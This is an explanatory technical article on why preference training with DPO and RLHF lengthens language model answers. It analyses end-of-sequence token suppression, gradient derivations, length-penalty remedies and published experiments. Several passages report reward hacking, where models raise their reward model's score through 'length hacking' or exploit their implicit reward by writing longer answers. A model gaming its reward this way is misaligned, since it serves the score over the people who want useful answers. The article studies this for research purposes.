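# End-of-sequence suppression and the growth of response length under preference training

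## How a language model ends a response

A large language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time until it produces a symbol that ends the response. Chat models usually go through a late stage of preference training, in which people or other models compare candidate answers and the training pushes the model toward the preferred ones. Models often write longer answers after this stage. The answers may be longer because they contain more content. Alternatively, training may only have lowered the probability of the ending symbol, so that the model runs on past the point where it used to finish.

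The growth in length can be large. When Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization, a popular method, its average output length rose from 205 to 359 (*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*). In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), models trained the same way wrote longer answers on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data, so they had not simply copied the length of the preferred ones. Growth is common but not universal. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that the same method shortened answers on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, from 1,254 tokens to 921 for one starting model and from 580 to 533 for another.

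### Stopping as a choice of token

A token is the unit a model reads and writes: a common word, a piece of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3. At each step the network reads the prompt plus everything written so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$,

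$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) therefore write the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

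A language model ends a response through the same process it uses to choose every other token. Its vocabulary contains an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the response ends when the decoding rule selects it. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that EOS is a candidate like any other token. It becomes competitive after concluding phrases because the training data contains many complete answers that end that way. No separate component checks whether the answer is finished, and the only other way for a response to end is by reaching an externally imposed length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reliance on the model's own token choices with classical reinforcement learning, where the environment usually determines when an episode ends.

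The stop probability at a given point in a text is the probability that the next token ends the response. Chat models often have several tokens that do this, which complicates measurement. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) interprets the stop probability right after a given text as the share, weighted by probability, of all possible responses beginning with that text that end there.

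At each step, the network computes new logits from the text so far, and sampling from them determines whether the response ends. If sampling doesn't select EOS after the third sentence, it may still select it after the fourth.

### Reference model, RLHF and DPO

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on example instructions paired with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each example response usually ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the model learns to predict that token there just as it learns to predict words. The resulting model is normally the reference model, which is both the starting point for preference training and the baseline for measuring drift. The tuned model is the same network after preference training.

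*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as adding two stages to supervised fine-tuning. In the first, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give preferred responses higher scores. In the second, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable while penalising the language model for straying from the reference model. The score is typically given once, for the complete response, so it applies to the EOS token as well as every other token. If the reward model favours length for its own sake, the language model can raise its score by writing longer responses, which the paper lists as "length hacking" among the method's known failures.

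Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains without the reward model, using a fixed collection of response pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Its loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. A coefficient, β, sets how strongly the training holds the tuned model near the reference. Liu and colleagues and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* both report that lower values of β tend to give longer answers.

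### From stop probabilities to a distribution of lengths

Write $h_t$ for the probability that the response stops at step $t$, given that it has not stopped earlier, and $T$ for the step at which it does stop. For $T$ to equal $t$, decoding must pass over the stop at every earlier step and then take it:

$$P(T=t) = h_t \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} (1-h_s)$$

Response length can be described with survival analysis, where the event is the end of the response. The hazard $h_t$ is the probability that the model ends the response at step $t$, given that it has not ended earlier. Small changes in $h_t$ matter because they compound over many steps. The probability that a response reaches a given length is the product of the probabilities of not stopping at each earlier step.

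Extending the product over infinitely many steps gives the probability that the response never ends, a formula that appears in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022). This probability can be above zero even if the model has some chance of stopping at every step. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network whose stop probability at step $t$, $1/(e^t+1)$, is always above zero but shrinks so fast that the model finishes only about 70 percent of the time. They also prove that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, cannot fail in this way. A transformer of fixed depth keeps its internal activations within bounds however long the text grows, and that keeps the stop probability above some floor. This guarantee has little practical value, because a floor of one in a million still allows responses that average a million tokens, and the length cap would end them first.

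There is a subtlety in $h_t$ on which much of the dispute over longer answers turns. Different responses to one prompt arrive at step $t$ with different text behind them, so $h_t$ is an average. Du and colleagues write it out:

$$h_t = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\, p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid x)}{\sum_x p(x)}$$

The sums run over every text $x$ of $t-1$ tokens that contains no EOS, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model writes $x$ and $p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid x)$ is the stop probability right after it. Preference training can lower $p(\mathrm{EOS}\mid x)$ for a given $x$, which is called EOS suppression. It can also leave those values unchanged and shift $p(x)$ toward texts that are far from finished at step $t$, such as an answer that opens with a plan for eight sections. Either change lowers $h_t$ and lengthens responses, so the two cannot be distinguished from a histogram of lengths.

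### What a shift in the EOS logit does

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For stopping, the softmax denominator cancels and leaves

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{EOS}}}}{\sum_{v \neq \mathrm{EOS}} e^{z_v}}$$

Adding a constant $b$ to the EOS logit multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^b$, because the exponential of the EOS logit is multiplied by $e^b$ while those of the other logits don't change. With several stop tokens, adding $b$ to each has the same effect. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so if "However" was twice as probable as "Finally" before the shift, it still is. A constant added to the EOS logit at every step of decoding is called an EOS bias.

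Suppose a model's sentences all have 20 tokens, and that it can stop only at the end of a sentence, each time with probability 0.2. Its responses then average 1/0.2 = 5 sentences, or 100 tokens. Lowering the EOS logit by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the odds of stopping from 0.25 to 0.125. The stop probability falls to 0.125/1.125, or 0.111, and the average rises to 9 sentences, or 180 tokens. The share of responses longer than ten sentences rises from about 11 percent to about 31 percent.

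The shift changes whether the model stops at about nine in a hundred sentence ends, but it makes the average response 80 percent longer. It does not change the content of the sentences, so the old model would have generated the same sixth sentence if it had continued that far.

The same shift changes the length of greedily decoded responses in jumps, because greedy decoding compares EOS with the most likely other token rather than with all other tokens together. Decoding stops when the EOS margin, the EOS logit minus the highest logit of any other token, is positive. Suppose the most likely first word of a next sentence in the invented model has probability 0.15. With EOS at 0.2, the margin is +0.29 and the response ends after one sentence. Subtracting 0.693 from the EOS logit lowers the margin to −0.41, so the response continues until a later point where the margin before the shift exceeds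 0.693. A response whose final margin was 2 would not change.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) adjusted the token scores of the pretrained Llama-2-7B with three hand-written rules, without fine-tuning it. One rule raised the EOS score steadily as the response grew. The others changed the scores of 15 words and penalised repetition. With all three rules, the model won 24.4 percent of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of itself, as judged by a language model. It won 2.4 percent with no rules and 10.4 percent with only the EOS rule removed, so much of the apparent improvement in its answers came from ending them in time.

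### Two accounts of longer answers

One explanation for the growth in response length under preference training is that the tuned model stops later. It would write much the same content as the reference model but assign a lower probability to stopping, as in the invented example. If so, at the end of an answer that the reference model finished, the tuned model should give a lower stop probability than the reference model does. Its longer answers should begin like the reference model's and continue past the point where those ended. Adding a constant EOS bias to the tuned model should restore the old lengths, with roughly the old content.

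The rival account is that the tuned model plans more content, such as extra sections, a longer list, or more caveats. "Plan" need only mean that the network's activations carry information early in the response about how much is to come. If so, the two models' answers should diverge well before the reference model would have stopped. Length should be partly predictable from the tuned model's activations before it has written anything, and the predicted length should increase with training. An EOS bias strong enough to restore the old lengths would cut answers off partway through.

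In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) deliberately shortened answers both by making models stop earlier and by changing what they wrote. They proved that under greedy decoding, a controller that only raises the logits of stop tokens must return the beginning of the unmodified answer and then stop. All 192 answers in one test set fit this pattern. In a closer audit of a smaller set, seven of the eight cuts fell mid-sentence. Instructing three open models to "Be concise" also shortened their answers, by 36 to 50 percent, but the models wrote different, smaller answers instead of cutting the original ones short.

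Decent evidence suggests that a response's length is partly settled before the model begins writing. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a length probe, a simple linear predictor, on a model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, its predictions of total length were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the best single guess applied to every problem. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes for other features of a coming response, such as which character a story will choose, do well at the start, worse in the middle and better again toward the end. But the prompt does not fix the length, and chance can still play a large part at each possible stopping point. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten fresh answers to each problem, a typical answer differed by about 35 tokens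 from the median of the other nine.

Preference training can also change content without changing length much. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied models that describe images. One preference-tuned model wrote slightly longer captions than its base model (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 against 3.2). Lee then applied a negative EOS bias to this model and two others so that they would stop later. The longer captions recovered only 2 to 9 percent of the lost coverage of objects, and about 95 percent of the added mentions repeated kinds of object already named. All three models came from one base model, and Lee tested them with one prompt under greedy decoding, so the result may not carry over to open-ended chat.

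The two accounts can both be true of the same growth in length, because a model that writes token by token can carry out a plan for length only through its token choices, including the choice to stop. A diffusion language model instead fills in a whole stretch of text over repeated passes. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), such a model was asked for two sentences on photosynthesis. After its first pass, it had marked nearly everything beyond position 55 as empty, although it had not yet settled on the words. The final answer took 50 tokens. A token-by-token model has no such first pass, but it may keep a running count. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies a model told to write a sentence with a set number of words. The model does this almost without error up to ten words, and the paper traces the ability to components it names "countdown" heads.

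Suppose the reference model tends to give three reasons and the tuned model five. After the third reason, given the same text, the tuned model will have a lower stop probability. The measurement will register this as EOS suppression, although the cause is a larger plan for the response. EOS suppression also affects content. If training only lowers the EOS logit, the model still has to write something after the old ending, and it computes every later token from text that includes this addition.

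## How DPO changes the probability of stopping

The DPO loss compares the probabilities of two complete responses and has no term for length. Each response's probability includes the probability of stopping where that response ended.

### The loss, token by token

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, $p$ for the probabilities of the tuned model and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those of the reference model. For one pair the loss is

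$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity $\beta \log (p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was. Training lowers the loss by widening the reward gap $\Delta$.

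The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The last token, $y_T$, is EOS. In a 300-token response, it supplies one of the 300 terms in the implicit reward, but the other 299 also depend on the stop probability $h_t$. For example, the probability of "However" after a full stop is $1-h_t$, the probability of not stopping there, times the probability of "However" among the tokens that continue the text. The implicit reward of a response therefore rises whenever the tuned model becomes more likely to continue at a point where the response continued.

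*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident errors after preference training, derives how the loss acts on each logit. At a step where the chosen response continues with token $y_t$, gradient descent moves the logit of any token $v$ in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y_t] - p(v)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$ is 1 for the token in the response at step $t$ and 0 for all others. So the chosen response lowers the EOS logit by the stop probability at every step where it continues, and raises it by one minus the stop probability where it ends. For the rejected response, the signs are reversed. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the pair's weight and applies equally to every token of both responses. When training starts, the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has weight $\beta/2$.

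### A pair that differs only in where it ends

Suppose the rejected response is "a b EOS" and the chosen one is "a b c d EOS". The terms for "a" and "b" appear in both responses and cancel. Leaving out the reference model's terms, which training cannot change, the difference between the two log-probabilities is

$$\log p(c \mid ab) - \log p(\mathrm{EOS} \mid ab) + \log p(d \mid abc) + \log p(\mathrm{EOS} \mid abcd)$$

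The terms for "c" and for EOS after "a b" belong to the same step, so they share a softmax denominator, which cancels in their difference and leaves $z_c - z_{\mathrm{EOS}}$. After "a b", training therefore raises the logit of "c", lowers the EOS logit by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. After "a b c d", it raises the EOS logit.

With invented stop probabilities, the pushes on the EOS logit come out as follows, in units of the pair's weight.

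| Text so far | Stop probability | Push from chosen response | Push from rejected response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| a b | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| a b c | 0.1 | −0.1 | none | −0.1 |
| a b c d | 0.5 | +0.5 | none | +0.5 |

A model that followed this table exactly would suppress EOS after "a b" and make it more likely after "a b c d". It would therefore stop later, but this looks more like a plan for a longer response than a weaker general tendency to stop.

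### The push on a bias shared by all positions

Real networks cannot follow the table exactly, because the same weights compute the EOS logit after every text. A change that lowers it after "a b" will tend to lower it elsewhere. The extreme case is a single bias $b$ added to the EOS logit after every text. The calculation below of how DPO changes $b$ does not come from a published paper, but it uses only the gradient already given.

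Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the stop probabilities at all steps of a response, including the last. Raising $b$ slightly changes the log-probability of the response by $1 - H(y)$ per unit: the 1 comes from the single EOS token, and each step subtracts its stop probability. In the difference between the two responses the 1s cancel, and gradient descent moves the bias in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[H(y_l) - H(y_w)\big]$$

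In the worked pair, the rejected response has a sum of 1.0 and the chosen response has a sum of 1.6. The push is −0.6 times the weight, the total of the last column in the table. Each step adds zero or more to $H$, so longer responses tend to have larger sums. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, the pairs will on average push the probability of EOS down in general.

At the first training step, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so swapping a pair's chosen and rejected labels exactly reverses its push on a shared EOS bias. The average push is zero in any dataset where chosen and rejected responses have the same average $H$, so any net push at this step comes from the data. The loss itself can favor raising or lowering the bias only later, when some pairs have more weight than others.

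The calculation has limits. Many models, including Llama, have no separate bias parameter for EOS, so a general fall in its probability has to come through weights that also serve other purposes. A large network may instead learn much of the position-by-position pattern in the table. The formula also describes only one small step, while common optimisers rescale gradients and training takes thousands of steps.

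Preference data are also often off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the responses. When a model samples its own responses, $H$ averages exactly 1, because each response stops once and the stop probabilities add up to the expected number of stops. The average can differ from 1 for text the model didn't write. A long chosen response that is mostly code may contain few points where the model gives EOS much probability, so its $H$ may be smaller than that of a short rejected paragraph. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes another complication with such data, the "squeezing effect". When training lowers the probability of an already improbable token, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most probable, which may be EOS at the end of a sentence.

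*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers removed termination tokens from the DPO loss, in both chosen and rejected responses, because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. They hypothesized that the loss pushes a token present in both responses to become both more and less likely. The table shows this conflict, but EOS would still be under pressure without the EOS terms. In the worked pair, raising "c" and "d" would still lower the EOS logit by 0.8 and 0.1, and the +0.5 at the end would disappear. The push on a shared bias would go from −0.6 to −0.9.

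### Answers twice as long

The standard demonstration of the problem is *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Park, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn. They used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Although the chosen responses were only 5 to 8 percent longer, DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the datasets. On dialogue, answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, also peaked there, and further training only added length and drift from the reference model.

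A modest shift in the EOS logit would be enough to produce such growth. In a hypothetical model that ends the response after each sentence with probability 0.2, doubling the average length takes a shift of −0.81. A small imbalance in length also recurs across the whole dataset, always in the same direction, whereas the reasons for preferring one answer's content to another's differ from prompt to prompt.

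Park and colleagues looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance on answers generated by the tuned models. They concluded that DPO, like RLHF, exploits its reward outside the range of the data it was trained on.

A constant EOS shift does not explain this result well. In the invented model, a shift that halves the odds of stopping adds 0.105 to a response's log-ratio each time the response continues past a sentence end, and subtracts 0.588 at the final stop. Longer responses would then have higher implicit rewards regardless of who wrote them, including responses in the dataset. Other differences between responses may have hidden the correlation in the dataset, but a shift that depends on the text explains the pattern more easily.

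Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to $\Delta$, where $|y|$ is the length of a response. The penalty changes only the weight of each pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, and at 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Park and colleagues found that the responses of penalised models stayed close in length to those of the reference model. The penalised models' win rates were about 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summaries than those of unpenalised models with responses of similar length.

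A follow-up from an overlapping group qualifies this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when training kept the tuned model close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change learns simple features such as length first. The length penalty did not stop win rates from falling as the model drifted further from the reference, and it may have made the decline worse.

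### Whether the loss favours length by itself

Two other papers from 2024 attribute the growth in length to how the loss is computed as well as to the data. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) note that DPO computes a response's reward as a sum over its tokens. A chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one contributes many more terms, so its reward is "overestimated", while the reward of a shorter chosen response is underestimated. They argue that the overestimated pairs then dominate the gradient.

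That last step doesn't follow from the loss. In their gradient formula, the weight of a pair contains $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which shrinks as the reward gap $\Delta$ grows, so an overestimated reward would make a pair count for less. A longer response adds more token terms to the gradient, but this is true of rejected responses too.

DPO tends to make most tokens less probable in both chosen and rejected responses, as Liu, Liu and Cohan observed in their 7-billion-parameter model. Suppose the average token has lost 0.05 in log-probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. A chosen response of 300 tokens then has a log-ratio of −15, and a rejected response of 200 tokens has one of −10. The reward gap $\Delta$ is −0.5, and the factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which weights the pair's gradient, is 0.62. If the lengths are swapped, the gap is +0.5 and the factor is 0.38. Pairs with the longer chosen response therefore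 get about 1.6 times the weight, so training would lower the probability of EOS even on a dataset balanced for length. If the average token had gained probability, the imbalance would be reversed.

Measurements support the reversed version. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined the DPO loss on 1,000 random pairs and found that it was larger when the chosen response was the longer one. A larger loss means a smaller reward gap, which gives the pair more weight in training. The paper also concludes that training concentrates on the pairs that teach the model to write longer responses.

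An experiment by Liu, Liu and Cohan supports the same conclusion. They trained the same model with a variant of the loss that leaves out the reference model, so it sums plain log-probabilities. These are always negative, so longer responses have lower totals. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore usually start with a negative gap and nearly full weight, while pairs with a shorter chosen response often start with almost no weight. Average length reached 744 tokens, about twice the average under DPO. Removing the reference model may account for part of the difference in another way, since it also keeps the trained model from drifting.

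*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead argues that the standard summed loss implicitly penalises verbosity, because the model must give high probability to every token of the chosen response. This overlooks the reference model, which gives every token a log-ratio of zero at the start of training, however long the response. Answers also grew most in the variant without a reference model, where the argument should apply best.

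Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses and find that the ratio of the derivatives is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p(y_w)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p(y_l)}\right| = \frac{p(y_l)}{p(y_w)}$$

Long responses have very small probabilities, so the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is much larger for the longer response in a pair. On one reading, when the chosen response is longer, training therefore concentrates on making it more likely. When the rejected response is longer, training concentrates on making it less likely, but this doesn't necessarily make the short chosen response more likely, and the model becomes verbose as a result of this asymmetry.

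However, training adjusts the model's weights, not whole-response probabilities directly. A change in the weights moves a tiny probability by a proportionally tiny amount, which cancels the ratio. The log-probabilities of both responses get the same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, at any length. If every token had probability 0.5, the ratio above would be about $10^{30}$ for responses of 300 and 200 tokens, but both would still get the same factor in the actual update.

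### Separating the data from the loss

A remedy can work even if its derivation is faulty. The remedies also allow a more direct test, because training on the same data with a different loss shows how much of the growth in response length depends on the loss.

SamPO (Lu and colleagues) randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both sums have the same number of terms. In the worked pair, each token of the chosen response would be kept with probability 3/5, and the expected push on a shared EOS bias would shrink from −0.6 to −0.36. LD-DPO (Liu, Bai and colleagues) leaves token probabilities unchanged up to the length of the shorter response and raises later ones to a power between 0 and 1, where a power of 0 removes the later tokens from the sum.

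Average response lengths in tokens, from the papers that introduced the two methods:

| Paper and starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 | – |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | – |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues, Llama3-8B base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |

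In the newest comparison, reported in *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four human annotators. DPO lengthened the answers of a half-billion-parameter model from 289 tokens to 385, and those of Llama-3.1-8B from 310 to 378. With R-DPO, the answers were 311 and 317 tokens long. With SamPO, the small model's answers were 421 tokens, longer than with DPO, and the larger model's were 383, about the same as with DPO.

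SamPO equalises the number of terms, which should remove the loss's own contribution to length. Its record is weak, so this evidently does not remove whatever makes answers grow. In all six settings that Liu, Bai and colleagues tried on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, SamPO's answers were shorter than DPO's but still longer than the starting model's. In the original paper, SamPO cut Pythia's dialogue answers from 250 tokens to 113 but lengthened the Reddit summaries from 54 to 70.

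The two sets of results for Llama3-8B-Instruct also differ on how much DPO lengthens responses. Both groups trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, but one saw no growth while the other saw 21 percent. Their length figures for the model before DPO also differ by almost 100 tokens on the same benchmark, so the groups probably generated or counted answers differently. The growth depends on the training recipe as well as on the loss and the data.

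LD-DPO gives the strongest evidence that changing the loss can be enough to prevent longer answers. Across the six settings, DPO lengthened AlpacaEval 2 answers by 8 to 41 percent, while LD-DPO, trained on the same data, left them slightly shorter than before training in all six. Liu, Bai and colleagues tuned LD-DPO's exponent for each model, which makes its results look better. On MT-Bench, a different set of prompts, plain DPO shortened one of their models' answers from 359 tokens to 321.

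However, their ablation does not support their claim that the pull toward longer chosen responses is the primary cause. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, correcting only the chosen responses reduced response length by 41 tokens on AlpacaEval 2, and correcting only the rejected ones reduced it by 42. On MT-Bench, the reductions were 21 and 40 tokens.

LD-DPO also fits the EOS account poorly. With a power of 0, the worked pair keeps the push of −1.0 after "a b" and loses both later pushes, including the +0.5 that teaches the model to stop after "a b c d". The push on a shared bias grows from −0.6 to −1.0, though it grows equally in the other direction in pairs with a longer rejected response. One invented pair is weak evidence, but the method probably works more by changing the weights of pairs, or through what the model learns about content, than by affecting EOS directly.

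Many datasets favour length. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, notes that language models used as annotators usually give higher scores to longer responses, and derives a length-normalised loss as one way to counter this.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the direction of the length imbalance by training Tulu2-13B on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one with longer chosen responses and one with shorter ones. The average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the long-chosen set and 40.6 after training on the short-chosen set. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the scores were 37.9 and 6.0. They attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards, and training with SamPO on the same short-chosen pairs restored the average to 49.7. A general rise in EOS probability is another possible cause, since pairs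 with shorter chosen responses push the shared bias upward and a model that stops too soon will fail many instructions.

Ferrara and colleagues tried to remove the annotators' bias directly by adding a learned parameter to $\Delta$ for how much annotators favour a response at least 1.5 times as long as its rival, so that the tuned model would not have to learn that preference. This removed 45 to 51 percent of DPO's lengthening. The rest could come from smaller differences in length, which the threshold ignores, from content that annotators valued for good reason, or from the loss. R-DPO removed 77 to 89 percent but overcorrected, with its implicit reward favouring the shorter response in pairs with a large difference in length. At its published strength of 0.02, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens.

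In the same experiment, DPO increased length much more than markdown use, a difference that neither the data nor the loss explains alone. MultiPref's annotators favoured markdown formatting about as strongly as length. In comparisons where only one response had the feature, that response won about 73 percent of the time in both cases. DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers, but the share of answers with markdown rose only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. On the larger model, that share barely changed. The implicit reward did reflect the preference for markdown, so the model had learned the preference even though its use of markdown changed little.

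Stopping may be unusually easy to shift because the choice recurs at every sentence end, while the choice to use markdown often occurs only once, near the beginning. The comparison is imperfect, since a token count registers small changes that a yes-or-no measure of formatting misses. Still, equal preferences in the labels produced very unequal changes in behaviour, and Liu, Liu and Cohan found that EOS lost more probability under DPO than any other common token.

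## How reinforcement learning from a reward model changes the probability of stopping

In RLHF, unlike DPO, the model learns from responses it generates during training. Reinforcement learning treats every token as an action, and EOS is the action that ends the episode and collects the reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out this framing in detail. Whether stopping is the better action at a given point depends on how the score of the response so far compares with the scores of the longer responses it could become.

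### The odds of stopping at the optimum

RLHF maximises the average, over responses $y$ that the tuned model writes, of

$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Training maximizes the reward model's average score, $R(y)$ for each response $y$, minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its strength. The objective is highest when $p(y)$ is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$.

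Take a text $x$ at which the response could end. The odds of stopping there are the probability of the response that ends at $x$, divided by the total probability of all responses that go on. Write $R(x)$ for the score of the response that ends at $x$, and define the soft value of continuing as

$$C(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{R(y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ continues past } x\right]$$

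The average runs over the ways in which the reference model would continue. With $h$ for the stop probability after $x$, dividing the two totals gives

$$\log\frac{h}{1-h} = \log\frac{h_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-h_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{R(x) - C(x)}{\beta}$$

Suppose continuing is worth 0.1 more than stopping and β is 0.05. The log-odds of stopping fall by 2, which divides the odds by 7.4. If the stop probability was 0.2, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.034, and the new probability is about 0.033. A gain of 0.1 is small compared with the spread of reward model scores in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9. The paper also set β to 0.05.

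Each extra sentence can add much less than 0.1 to the reward and still have this effect. Suppose the reward model adds 0.0095 per sentence in the invented model that stops after each sentence with probability 0.2. At every sentence end, continuing is then worth 0.1 more than stopping, because the soft value includes every sentence that might follow and gives the longest continuations the most weight. The average response grows from 5 sentences to about 31. At 0.0112 per sentence, the average inside $C(x)$ becomes infinite, and only a length cap would end the response.

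Under the KL penalty, length is penalized only where the tuned model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. With a reward of 0.0095 per sentence, each decision to continue becomes 1.21 times as probable as before. The penalty for this change is also 0.0095, which cancels the reward for the sentence. This balance holds generally. By an identity in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), every response to a prompt has the same reward at the optimum once the penalty is subtracted.

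The stop probability after a given text can also fall when the reward model has no preference for length. Suppose continuing is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.1. The average gain is zero, but the exponential gives more weight to the good continuations, so the soft value of continuing exceeds $R(x)$ by 0.066. A stop probability of 0.2 then falls to 0.062. Responses need not get longer overall, because the tuned model is more likely to stop where the score is already unusually good. A researcher who compared the two models only at the ends of the reference model's answers could therefore find EOS suppression even if responses had not grown longer.

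The same arithmetic applies to every other token. If one opening has a soft value 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by the same factor of 7.4. A reward for length will therefore favour an opening that introduces a list of eight tips, as well as a later stop. How much each contributes to the growth in length depends on how early the eventual length of the reference model's text can be predicted.

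### Length and reward in three datasets

The standard study of length in RLHF is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of preferences with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted responses into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

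| Dataset | Source of preferences | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain within length bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, open questions | Human raters | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, dialogue | Synthetic | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. This estimate rests on few comparisons, since the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. A run with a KL penalty three times as strong gave more overlap, and 15.1 percent of its reward gain occurred within length bins. DPO on the same three datasets also lengthened answers, but less, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens.

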